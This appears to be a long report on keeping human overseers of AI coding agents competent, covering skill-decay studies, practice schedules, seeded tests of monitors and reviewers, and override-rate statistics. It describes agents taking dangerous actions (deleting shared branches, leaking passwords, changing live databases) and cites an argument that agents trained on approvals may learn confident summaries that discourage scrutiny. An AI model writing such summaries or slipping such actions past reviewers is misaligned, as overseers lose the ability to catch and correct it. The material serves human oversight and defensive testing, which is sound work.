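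Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots worked with automation, so the experiment cannot distinguish skills they had lost from skills they had never mastered. It also cannot rule out lower effort. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). They may have let their skills decay by paying little attention to the automation over the years, or they may have been less attentive that day.

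An older experiment did have a baseline. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but they got significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations. This is evidence of lost skill, though after a complete break from flying rather than after supervising a machine.

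Lenharo's article also describes accountants who had used an automated accounting system, one without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team. One group of accountants can't show how common such forgetting is, but ten years of disuse is closer to what a company would face than three months.

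These findings suggest that engineers on the coding team will forget how to work out why a database is in the wrong state sooner than they forget how to type a command, even though overseers need the diagnostic skill more.

### Skills people never learn

New engineers who work with AI may fail to learn a skill in the first place, rather than lose one they had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers two tasks in a Python library that was new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which ran the trial, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

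The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors. People who coded by hand had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably helped them learn. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who handed over all the work scored 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts scored 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

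The quiz came straight after the task, so it does not show what either group would have remembered a month later. For longer-term evidence, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a working paper on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, which estimates that using AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. The students were not randomly assigned, so the estimate relies on statistical assumptions. Trattner also cites an experiment on a decision-making task in which AI helped at the time and the researchers detected no later harm.

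### Effort after the tool has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, on what happens just after people lose access to AI. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, where it would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers did not affect their pay.

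| Task | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group and control group | Skipped: AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants could solve three with the AI's help but not without it. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

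These experiments don't measure lost skill, because adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Lower effort explains part of the gap between the AI group and the control group, but if the AI group had correctly solved all the extra problems it skipped, the gap would have shrunk by only about half in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers. Some of these may be due to carelessness and others to missed practice, since the control group had just worked through the same problems by hand and seen the solution after each mistake.

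In the second experiment, 61% of AI users mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Here too, people chose how to use the AI. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who let an agent do the work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge. As their judgement weakens, these overseers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan says, and so approve more bad actions. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries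 that discourage scrutiny further.

This argument depends on two claims, that overseeing agents weakens people's skills and that weaker skills make them worse overseers. There is reasonable evidence for the second. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners, although both groups were small.

There is much less evidence for the first, because most studies concern people who do a task with AI and then without it. The closest to oversight is an experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a simple browser game. Some used an agent that edited their code, so they mainly gave it instructions and reviewed its changes. Others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

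The agent users finished faster and produced more accurate code, but they did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it behaved. In both groups, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better. When everyone had to extend their game without the agent, the agent users did slightly better, mainly because they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for this difference in starting code, the agent users did worse.

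This result supports part of the argument, because an overseer who does not understand the code is poorly placed to oversee it. But the study measured how well students understood one program after one session. Failing to understand one program is closer to poor situation awareness than to lost skill, and the students might have been just as good as before at understanding the next one.

Other short-term evidence is mixed. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but that looks like fatigue, which rest might cure. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught more silent defects in the second round, after learning how they had done in the first, so people can evidently get better at overseeing when they find out what they missed. Someone who reads hundreds of commands a day also gets practice at reading them, even if they are forgetting how to write them.

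Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a long plan that the person has to follow as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons agents might be different, but the evidence behind them is weak, consisting largely of overseers' own reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that this study had only 54 participants and that its analysis drew a published critique.

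Two meta-analyses cited in the same review give the objection some support. They covered 79 and 54 classroom studies and found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a student using a calculator still decides what to calculate, and an agent can take over that decision too, so the comparison is only mildly reassuring.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because people need judgement to use an explanation and no display can cure the fatigue of a long session. This seems right. In Casner's experiment, five of the 16 pilots never checked the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit.

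The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on progress nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human ratings can't fix the problem if the raters no longer judge carefully. Even a strong believer in alignment would need a way to check the agents in the meantime, so the objection gives the coding team little reason to let its engineers' skills lapse.

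The broad claim therefore remains a plausible hypothesis. It is most convincing for skills that overseers stop using, such as repairing a database by hand, and least convincing for skills they use all day. To test it, a company could randomly assign engineers to spend six months either overseeing agents or writing code, then ask both groups to find dangerous actions in the same unfamiliar logs.

### A protocol for measuring unassisted performance

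The coding team can run a smaller version of that test, provided it starts before the monitor arrives. Trattner's protocol is a useful model. It is for people who check online claims with AI, but it separates two quantities that any team could confuse:

tool-removal cost = score with the tool − score without it

transfer effect = later unassisted score after working with the tool − later unassisted score after the comparison activity

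In Trattner's invented example, people score 20 points higher with the tool than without it. A week or two later, they score 70% unassisted, the same as people who practised by hand and 10 points higher than people who had no practice. A large drop in scores when the tool is removed can therefore reflect how much the tool helps rather than a loss of skill.

Before switching on the monitor, the team records a baseline for each engineer. The engineer reads a set of commands, with the user's request and the relevant logs, and says whether to block each one. For a few dangerous commands, the engineer also explains what would happen and how to repair the damage, since the pilots' results suggest that the ability to diagnose a problem fades faster than the ability to notice one. New engineers have no earlier skill to lose, so the team should compare their progress with that of colleagues who learned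 without the monitor.

A comparison group helps separate the monitor's effect on scores from the effects of changes in the agent, busier work and practice with the test. The team can randomly choose half of its engineers to get the monitor first, then give it to the other half six months later. The estimated effect is the first group's change in score minus the second group's. In this invented example, scores fell by 14 points in the first group and 4 in the second, so the estimated effect is a loss of 10 points.

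| Dangerous commands caught without the monitor | Before | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who had the monitor | 80% | 66% | −14 points |
| Engineers still waiting for it | 78% | 74% | −4 points |

Engineers may remember commands they have seen before, so each test needs new commands of similar difficulty. The team can prepare two sets, A and B, and have half of each group start with A and the other half with B. Both sets need the same share of dangerous commands, because when problems are rare, people miss a larger share of them. The team should also count false alarms.

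A single later test can't distinguish a bad week from a steady decline, so the team might test at three, six and twelve months. In one of these tests, it could tell a random half of the engineers that the result matters and offer them a reward for accuracy. If they do much better than the rest, low effort is part of the problem. The team could also retest people after two weeks without the monitor. A quick recovery would suggest that they had been relying on it out of habit, although two weeks of manual practice could also have restored lost skill.

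A small team will find it hard to collect enough cases. To detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of dangerous commands that one group catches, the team needs about 80 dangerous commands per test. If it also subtracts the change in the comparison group, it needs about 160 per test in each group. Eight engineers in each group could supply this by judging 20 dangerous commands each, plus the harmless ones. With fewer cases, the team could detect only a much larger fall.

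Skills may have declined even when a test finds no significant change. Trattner recommends deciding in advance what size of change is too small to matter, then checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls within that margin. For Norway's experienced doctors, the interval runs from a drop of about 4.5 points to a rise of about 2, which fits within a margin of five points but not three.

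Engineers may also worry that managers will use their scores against them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. Reporting only group results would reduce that risk and lose little useful information, because 20 dangerous commands are too few to estimate any one engineer's skill accurately.

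## Keeping overseers in practice

The coding team can slow its engineers' loss of skill by giving them regular practice. Practice takes time from other work, so the team has to choose which skills to cover. Someone who takes over from an agent may need four skills.

| Skill | Example | Use once the monitor is running |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an abnormal case | Seeing that a deletion reaches shared branches | Daily, but only on the few commands the monitor flags |
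| Diagnosing it | Working out that the agent switched to the live database 20 steps earlier | Occasionally, when a flagged command is hard to explain |
| Acting under time pressure | Cancelling a clean-up job before it erases customer accounts | A few times a year |
| Doing the underlying task | Finishing a half-completed database change by hand | Rarely, if the agent makes all the changes |

How urgently a skill needs practice depends partly on whether the first attempt has to succeed. Tatel (2023) points out in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that people usually start badly after a long break but improve quickly. An engineer with a free afternoon can relearn a database repair on a copy before touching the real database, but there is no time to relearn how to cancel a job that must be stopped within ten minutes.

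### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combines 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and then retested them. It measures the loss of skill in standard deviations. A loss of 1.3 puts the average person at about the tenth percentile of people who have just finished training.

| Time without practice | Results | Average loss, in standard deviations |
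|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | 0.0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.0 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.5 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.9 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.7 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.4 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.0 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.3 (1.4 in the paper's abstract) |

The losses rise and fall because the studies in each row used different tasks, not because people remember more after two months than after ten days. The table is therefore not a sound basis for a training schedule. The comparison between kinds of task is more useful, though it has the same weakness. Cognitive tasks showed a loss of 1.15 and physical tasks 0.75. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also linked greater cognitive demands to greater loss.

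*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers 457 reports on skills that involve movement and estimates skill loss month by month. Without using the skills, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Arthur and colleagues also found much more loss in accuracy than in speed. An engineer who is out of practice may therefore still work quickly but make more mistakes.

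The 6.5-month figure is probably too optimistic for the coding team, because repairing a database takes a lot of thought and hardly any movement. Tatel, whose dissertation covers the same 457 reports, estimates that accuracy takes nine to 12 months to fall by one standard deviation. In the older analysis, which included purely mental tasks, people lost that much within a week. Part of the difference between the two results may come from artificial laboratory tasks, which Tatel found people forget faster than real ones.

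The evidence on long gaps is also limited, since nearly half of the gaps in Tatel's main analysis lasted a week or less. Arthur et al. (2025) say that most research on skill decay uses simple material such as word lists. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that researchers still have no definitive answer to how much skill people retain when they don't use it.

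Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly in studies where people occasionally performed the task during the gap, even if only in an earlier test. This is encouraging for a team with little time for practice, though speed showed no such benefit. These are comparisons between different studies, so something other than the extra practice may explain the difference.

### Comparing refreshers

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three kinds of refresher. They taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later, one group practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another group read that a town's water supply depended on them, then took a test with a single attempt and no manual. A third group rehearsed on a computer without running the plant, for example by putting the steps in order and finding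 errors in a written sequence. The remaining students had no refresher. In the third week, everyone started the plant without help.

The researchers ran the experiment three times with different procedures. The table gives the average number of mistakes on the final start-up as a share of the possible mistakes.

| Refresher | Fixed order of steps | Last steps depend on plant conditions | Two sequences at once |
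|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across the three experiments, students who had a refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than the test. The test and the rehearsal did not differ significantly. But the practice group had four attempts and the test group only one, so the advantage of practice over the test may come more from repetition than from the method.

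When students had to adapt to the plant's condition, the rehearsal group did worst, producing less than one litre of purified gas on average, compared with 160 litres for the test group and 106 for the practice group. Reviewing the steps may not prepare people to choose between them while the plant is running. The coding team should therefore have its engineers carry out repairs in a copy of the database, with the real tools, instead of only reading reports of past incidents.

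The students were novices, and the experiment ended only two weeks after training. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) reviewed 58 studies of complex mental skills, including some with gaps of up to three years, and concluded that even small refreshers help. *What should I do now?* reports that, in a workplace study, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster in emergencies after short virtual reality refreshers. The group was small, and trainees have less to forget than people who learned the job years ago.

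### Rules for pilots and reactor operators

Aviation and nuclear power both have established ways to keep people ready to take over. In its guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration makes each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand and asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. The agency also encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, with different combinations of the automation switched off, according to a passage that bLizZuE quotes in the pilots' forum thread *AC 120-123*.

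This guidance is not binding. According to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*, the FAA had already issued alerts on manual flying in 2013 and 2017.

Operators of US nuclear power reactors have to follow much more specific rules, which eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* sets out.

| Requirement | Interval |
|---|---|
| Work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts as an operator | Every quarter |
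| Pass an operating test | Every year |
| Practise starting up and shutting down the reactor, and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power | Every year |
| Practise responding to events such as a reactor trip, failed instruments or a faulty automatic control system | Every two years |
| Complete a requalification programme and pass a written examination | At most every 24 months |

Operators can do the drills on a simulator that closely matches their plant. A plant can also replace the standard list of drills with a programme based on a systematic analysis of the job, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves. The rule requires operators to pass but does not itself set a pass mark. If they fail, the commission may require more training before they return to their duties. Newer reactor rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require the plant to take anyone who fails the examination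 off licensed duties.

Operators who have worked too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume their duties. The rule exists because operators who have been away need to know the plant's current state as well as pass a test.

A pilot can practise flying an ordinary approach by hand with passengers on board because the FAA expects the other pilot to be ready to intervene. Reactor operators practise a loss of coolant in a simulator because causing one on a working reactor would be dangerous. The coding team can likewise practise routine database changes on real work and serious failures in a simulation.

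These rules are weaker evidence that the practice works than measurements of its effect would be. The FAA based its guidance on accidents and incidents in which poor control of the flight path played a part. Those events show that the skill matters, but not that occasional manual flying preserves it. A drill can also meet a requirement without covering the situation that people later face, as happened with the Air France 447 crew's airspeed training.

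The evidence from reactor operators is more hopeful. In Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator study, licensed crews handled plant failures about equally well at every degree of automation. Regular training may partly explain this, but the study had no untrained crews for comparison.

Pass rates would not settle the question either. If a test follows a refresher course, a good score shows what people learned on the course, and they may have forgotten a great deal before it. A regulator could find out more by testing crews before their refresher and randomly varying how long they wait for it. Until then, the best evidence for regular practice comes from experiments like Frank and Kluge's, which used students and short gaps.

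### Options for people who oversee AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers of AI agents regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They also suggest treating missed test errors as a sign that an overseer needs retraining. They did not test these proposals, but research on other jobs gives some idea of which are likely to work.

| Option | What it practises best | Evidence | Main drawback |
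|---|---|---|---|
| Do a share of real cases unassisted | The underlying task | Occasional use went with slower loss of accuracy in Tatel's analysis, but no trial with AI overseers | Real people bear the cost of mistakes |
| Rotate between doing the work and overseeing it | The task and knowledge of current systems | Proposal for preserving skill | An engineer on rotation may still let an agent do the work |
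| Replay past incidents | Recognition and diagnosis | Related rehearsal exercises gave mixed results in Frank and Kluge's experiments | People may remember the answer |
| Simulate failures | Acting under pressure and making repairs | Experiments in process control, and a legal requirement for reactor operators | Needs a realistic copy of the system |
| Supervise newcomers as they work by hand | All four skills | Experiments show that independent effort helps learning, but did not test this arrangement | Takes time from experienced engineers |

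Rotation preserves overseers' skills only if it includes doing the work by hand. An overseer who moves from one agent's alarms to another's gets no practice at repairing a database. The flight-simulation study of brief manual control measured monitoring rather than lasting skill.

Newcomers need more than a refresher. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied 124 people solving logic puzzles. Some could spend points on hints from a simulated AI that was always right. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more. How often they asked for hints made no difference once the researchers accounted for that share and for initial ability.

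That pattern could arise because keener people choose to work alone. The experiment also randomly varied the price of hints. People without AI improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66, and those with cheap hints by 1.32. The differences were in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

The coding team would do well to have a newcomer diagnose each problem and write a repair before seeing the agent's version. An experienced engineer would then check the repair before it runs. The team should also judge newcomers by what they can do alone, because people later did worse without AI hints than their results with hints had suggested.

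### A practice plan for the coding team

Suppose the team has eight engineers, any of whom may have to take over from an agent. This plan gives each engineer four hours of practice a month. The case counts and times are assumptions, which the team should replace with its own figures after a trial.

| Activity | Cases per person each month | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge unfiltered commands from past work, then see the answers | 60 | 30 minutes |
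| Diagnose replayed incidents before seeing the monitor's explanation | 3 | 45 minutes |
| Stop an agent and repair the damage in a copy of the database | 2 | 75 minutes |
| Make routine changes to the real database by hand | 2 | 90 minutes |

The 60 commands should be mostly harmless, like the agent's real commands. The replayed incidents should include some in which the monitor was wrong or raised no alert. Otherwise, engineers would practise only the failures the automation already handles.

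The simulated failures need a schedule. If the team lists ten kinds of failure and runs two drills a month, each engineer can practise the three most serious kinds every three months and the other seven about every seven months. If skill fades at a steady rate and halves in 6.5 months, engineers will lose about a quarter of the skill they gained on the serious failures before the next drill, and slightly more than half of what they gained on the others. The true losses may be larger because repairing a database is mainly mental work.

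The team can use each engineer's score on the first attempt at a drill, before they have had time to relearn, to adjust the schedule. A useful standard would require the engineer to stop the agent in time, identify everything it changed and restore the data without causing further loss. Engineers who meet it easily could wait longer before repeating that drill. Those who fail could practise it again with a colleague and work alongside someone else on emergency duty until they pass. Airlines can already do something similar under the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program, which bases training and evaluation on proficiency instead of fixed training hours.

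Practice for eight engineers takes 32 hours a month. If preparing the cases takes another eight hours and an hour of an engineer's time costs $100, the plan costs $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year. This estimate leaves out the cost of running a copy of the database. It also doesn't subtract the value of the routine changes, which someone would otherwise have had to supervise.

The plan pays for itself if

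*n* × *g* × *L* > annual cost,

where *n* is the number of takeovers a year, *g* is how much practice raises the chance of handling one well, and *L* is the cost of handling one badly. Suppose there are six takeovers a year, and practice raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. The plan would then prevent 1.8 failures a year, so it would be worth its cost if each failure costs more than about $27,000. If practice raised the chance by only ten points, a failure would have to cost more than $80,000.

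Losing customer records could easily cost more than that, but repairing a test database would not. *g* is the least certain number in the calculation, because no experiment has measured it for engineers who oversee agents. A team with few serious takeovers could start by training only the people on emergency duty.

### When unassisted work harms the people served

When overseers practise on real cases without AI, the people whose cases they handle may get worse results. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI support than with standard double reading. A clinic that returned to double reading for 1,000 women a year to keep its radiologists in practice would probably find one or two fewer cancers at those screenings.

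It would be better for the clinic to have radiologists practise on old mammograms with known outcomes, or read a new one unaided and then check it with AI before making the final decision. The second option takes more time, but the patient still gets the AI's help.

The coding team faces a similar choice. Suppose it switched off the classifier for a tenth of the agent's actions so that people could practise judging them. That tenth would contain one dangerous action every two days. At the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, nearly two more dangerous actions would get through each five-day week. The team can avoid this by hiding the classifier's verdict from the engineer while still letting the classifier block actions.

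Manual database changes also need a safeguard. The engineer can write the change without the agent, and the monitor can still check it before it runs. Practice should stop when an outage or an urgent deadline leaves no time to correct a mistake.

### Skills that people can give up

Some skills are not worth preserving. To find them, the team can list the situations in which it expects people to intervene and the skills each one requires. If an engineer can always pause the agent and restore a recent backup, nobody may need to repair individual tables by hand. Engineers would then do better to practise restoring backups.

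The fallback has to work when the automation fails. If the same outage can disable both the agent and the restoration tool, engineers still need to know the manual method. Recent changes also matter, since a midnight backup does not contain the orders customers placed that morning.

A skill can also become unnecessary for most of the team but not for everyone. If deleted accounts can be recovered for 30 days, two specialists who know how to restore them may be enough, or an engineer may have time to relearn the procedure from a good manual. If the accounts can be recovered for only 20 minutes, whoever is on duty must be able to restore them.

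The least obvious risk is losing a skill that supports another one. An engineer may never need to write a database change by hand again, but writing such changes may be how they learned to recognise a dangerous one, much as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Before dropping manual changes from the practice plan, the team could have half of its engineers stop making them and check whether those engineers' diagnoses get worse.

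## Testing whether the oversight works

A month of records might show that the coding team's engineers answered every case the monitor escalated and hardly ever refused one. The records would look the same if the engineers had clicked "approve" without reading. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that declaring human oversight doesn't prove it exists. It recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why they do so and how long they take. It also recommends reading individual cases, because a high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign. If only one command in 200 is dangerous, an engineer who refuses a fifth of all commands is wrong in nearly all of those refusals.

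### What a low override rate can mean

If an override means refusing something the agent proposes, then

override rate = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

where *p* is the base rate, *r* is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, and *f* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. The team's records contain only the total, and very different reviewers can produce the same one.

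| Dangerous actions | Share of them stopped | Harmless actions refused | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 20% | None | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | None | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This rule is useful if there are enough cases. Suppose five actions in 1,000 are dangerous and a reviewer stops 80% of the dangerous ones. That reviewer has about a 2% chance of overriding nothing in 1,000 actions, but a 67% chance of overriding nothing in 100. If the agent improves until only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the same reviewer will usually override nothing in 1,000.

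The rule also requires the team to know the agent's error rate, which it usually doesn't. A seeded test avoids this problem because the team knows the right answer to every case it inserts. Suppose two engineers have each approved their last 200 commands. If one then stops 17 of 20 seeded dangerous commands and the other stops three, the first is much better at catching danger, even though their approval records were identical.

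### Threat image projection

Many airports run seeded tests continuously using threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people monitoring radar and industrial inspectors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes threat image projection as a system that adds a fictional threat to the images of between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag. A screener who does not respond to a fictional threat in time gets a message about the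 miss, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

A screener's score is the share of fictional threats they catch. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass an image test before they resume work.

Buser and colleagues checked whether the TIP score predicts how well screeners find real items. At one European airport, they compared 1.2 million TIP results from 728 screeners with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the items. Those with a TIP score one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching an item, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79% for an average screener. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one set of data and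 none in another, so this much larger study is the best evidence that the score predicts real detection.

Screeners caught a larger share of fictional threats than of real ones, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats. The score is better suited to comparing groups of screeners or following a trend.

Seeding may also improve detection, because it makes threats less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with letter searches. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a T that was present in 10% of 250 displays. Detection improved when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, and false alarms stayed very rare.

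The benefit depended on what the researchers seeded. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the added displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If the coding team seeded only dangerous deletions, its engineers might get better at spotting deletions while still missing leaked passwords, and the problem wouldn't show up in their test scores.

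The same paper also cites some evidence from real airports that detection rose at those that adopted TIP compared with those that had not. The adopting airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how large the benefit is.

### Unrealistic and familiar tests

A fictional threat can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 threat image projection (TIP) images from their airport. About 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images in which the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only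 8% of those in which it was inside a bag.

The effect on scores seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search these images and found that threats at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot. They estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without that flaw. This estimate does not cover unrealistic scenarios such as the gun on the purse.

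Screeners may also learn the test images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, two image libraries each held about 250 objects, photographed from four angles. The average screener saw 345 test images every six months, enough to see each object about five times in four years. Average scores rose over that period, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. They recommend replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

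Screeners who meet threats only in tests may relax when they learn from a message that an alarm was not a test. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to keep running covert tests, which also cover bag searches and pat-downs. The coding team can reduce the same risk by keeping a refused command blocked until someone has investigated it, whether or not it was a test.

### Designing a test for the coding team

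The team should choose its seeded cases by type and severity, and pair each dangerous case with a harmless one that looks similar.

| Danger | Seeded case | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | Deletes branches that colleagues still use | Deletes the user's own finished branches |
| Wrong target | Changes the live database when the user meant the test copy | Makes the same change to the test copy |
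| Leak | Uploads a file containing a password to a public site | Uploads a file without secrets to private storage |
| Forbidden sequence | Emails a file into which the agent copied customer records ten steps earlier | Emails a file without customer data |

Without the harmless cases, an engineer who refused everything would get a perfect score. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses both kinds in a study of approval screens, in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions. Two of its four screens arrange identical facts differently, so comparing them would show whether the arrangement matters. The coding team could compare two versions of its prompt in the same way.

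Cases that engineers invent may be easier to catch than the agent's real mistakes, particularly for a monitor built on a similar AI model. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

*ρ* = share of the agent's own errors that the monitor misses / share of independently planted errors that it misses.

A ratio of 1 means that the monitor misses planted errors and the agent's own errors at the same rate. If it misses 10% of planted errors but 25% of the agent's own, *ρ* is 2.5, and the test with planted errors shows a catch rate of 90% when the rate for the agent's own errors is only 75%. The team can collect the agent's own errors by reviewing past incidents and by giving the agent difficult tasks in an isolated copy of the company's systems. The team needs to measure the ratio again when the agent model or the monitor model changes.

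The test must not cause harm. The safest method is Anthropic's, which changes only the text on the screen. The system holds the agent's real command and presents it for review after the engineer has answered the test. Someone outside the reviewing team should keep the list of tests, label them in the logs and suspend them during a real emergency. Engineers should know that tests happen but not when they will happen.

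Testing the approval screen alone cannot show whether refusing a command stops it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends following an action from approval to its lasting effect. The auditor checks whether the reviewer received the necessary evidence, whether a rejection blocks every route, and whether changing the action triggers a new request for approval. Ghanem's own approval queue, built to reserve certain decisions for people, failed this audit. The coding team can try the audit by having an engineer refuse a command that creates an empty file, then checking whether the file exists. Ghanem also recommends practising an emergency stop and recording how long it takes.

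### Testing people and the monitor, apart and together

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The monitor judges the seeded cases by itself | The monitor's catch rate |
| Engineers judge them without seeing its verdict | The engineers' catch rate |
| Cases go through the monitor and then to engineers as usual | The protection the company actually gets |
| Engineers see only cases that the monitor wrongly cleared | Their value as a backup |

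In the last test, a monitor that catches 83% of dangers will miss only about ten of 60 seeded cases, which is too few to measure how well engineers catch the dangers it misses. The team can instead run several hundred cases through the monitor in advance and show the engineers the ones it misses.

Tests should occur both early and late in long sessions. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and baggage screeners show a similar pattern. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, cites a study of threat image projection (TIP) data in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. An average over the whole day would hide such a decline.

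The team should also test what happens when the monitor is off. In an isolated copy of the system, the team can switch the monitor off without warning and measure how long engineers take to notice that the flags have stopped, and how many dangers they then catch unaided. Their ability to catch dangers unaided also needs tracking over months.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose engineers stop 17 of 20 seeded dangers, or 85%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

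(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *q* is the observed share, *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 64% to 95%. The engineers may therefore be missing one danger in 20 or more than one in three. Even a perfect 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 84%.

For a margin of error *m*, the team needs roughly

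*n* = 1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *m*².

If the true rate is near 80%, a margin of ten points requires about 62 tests (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01), and a margin of five points requires about 246. Both figures hold only if the tests are independent, so a team that gives many tests to a few people needs more.

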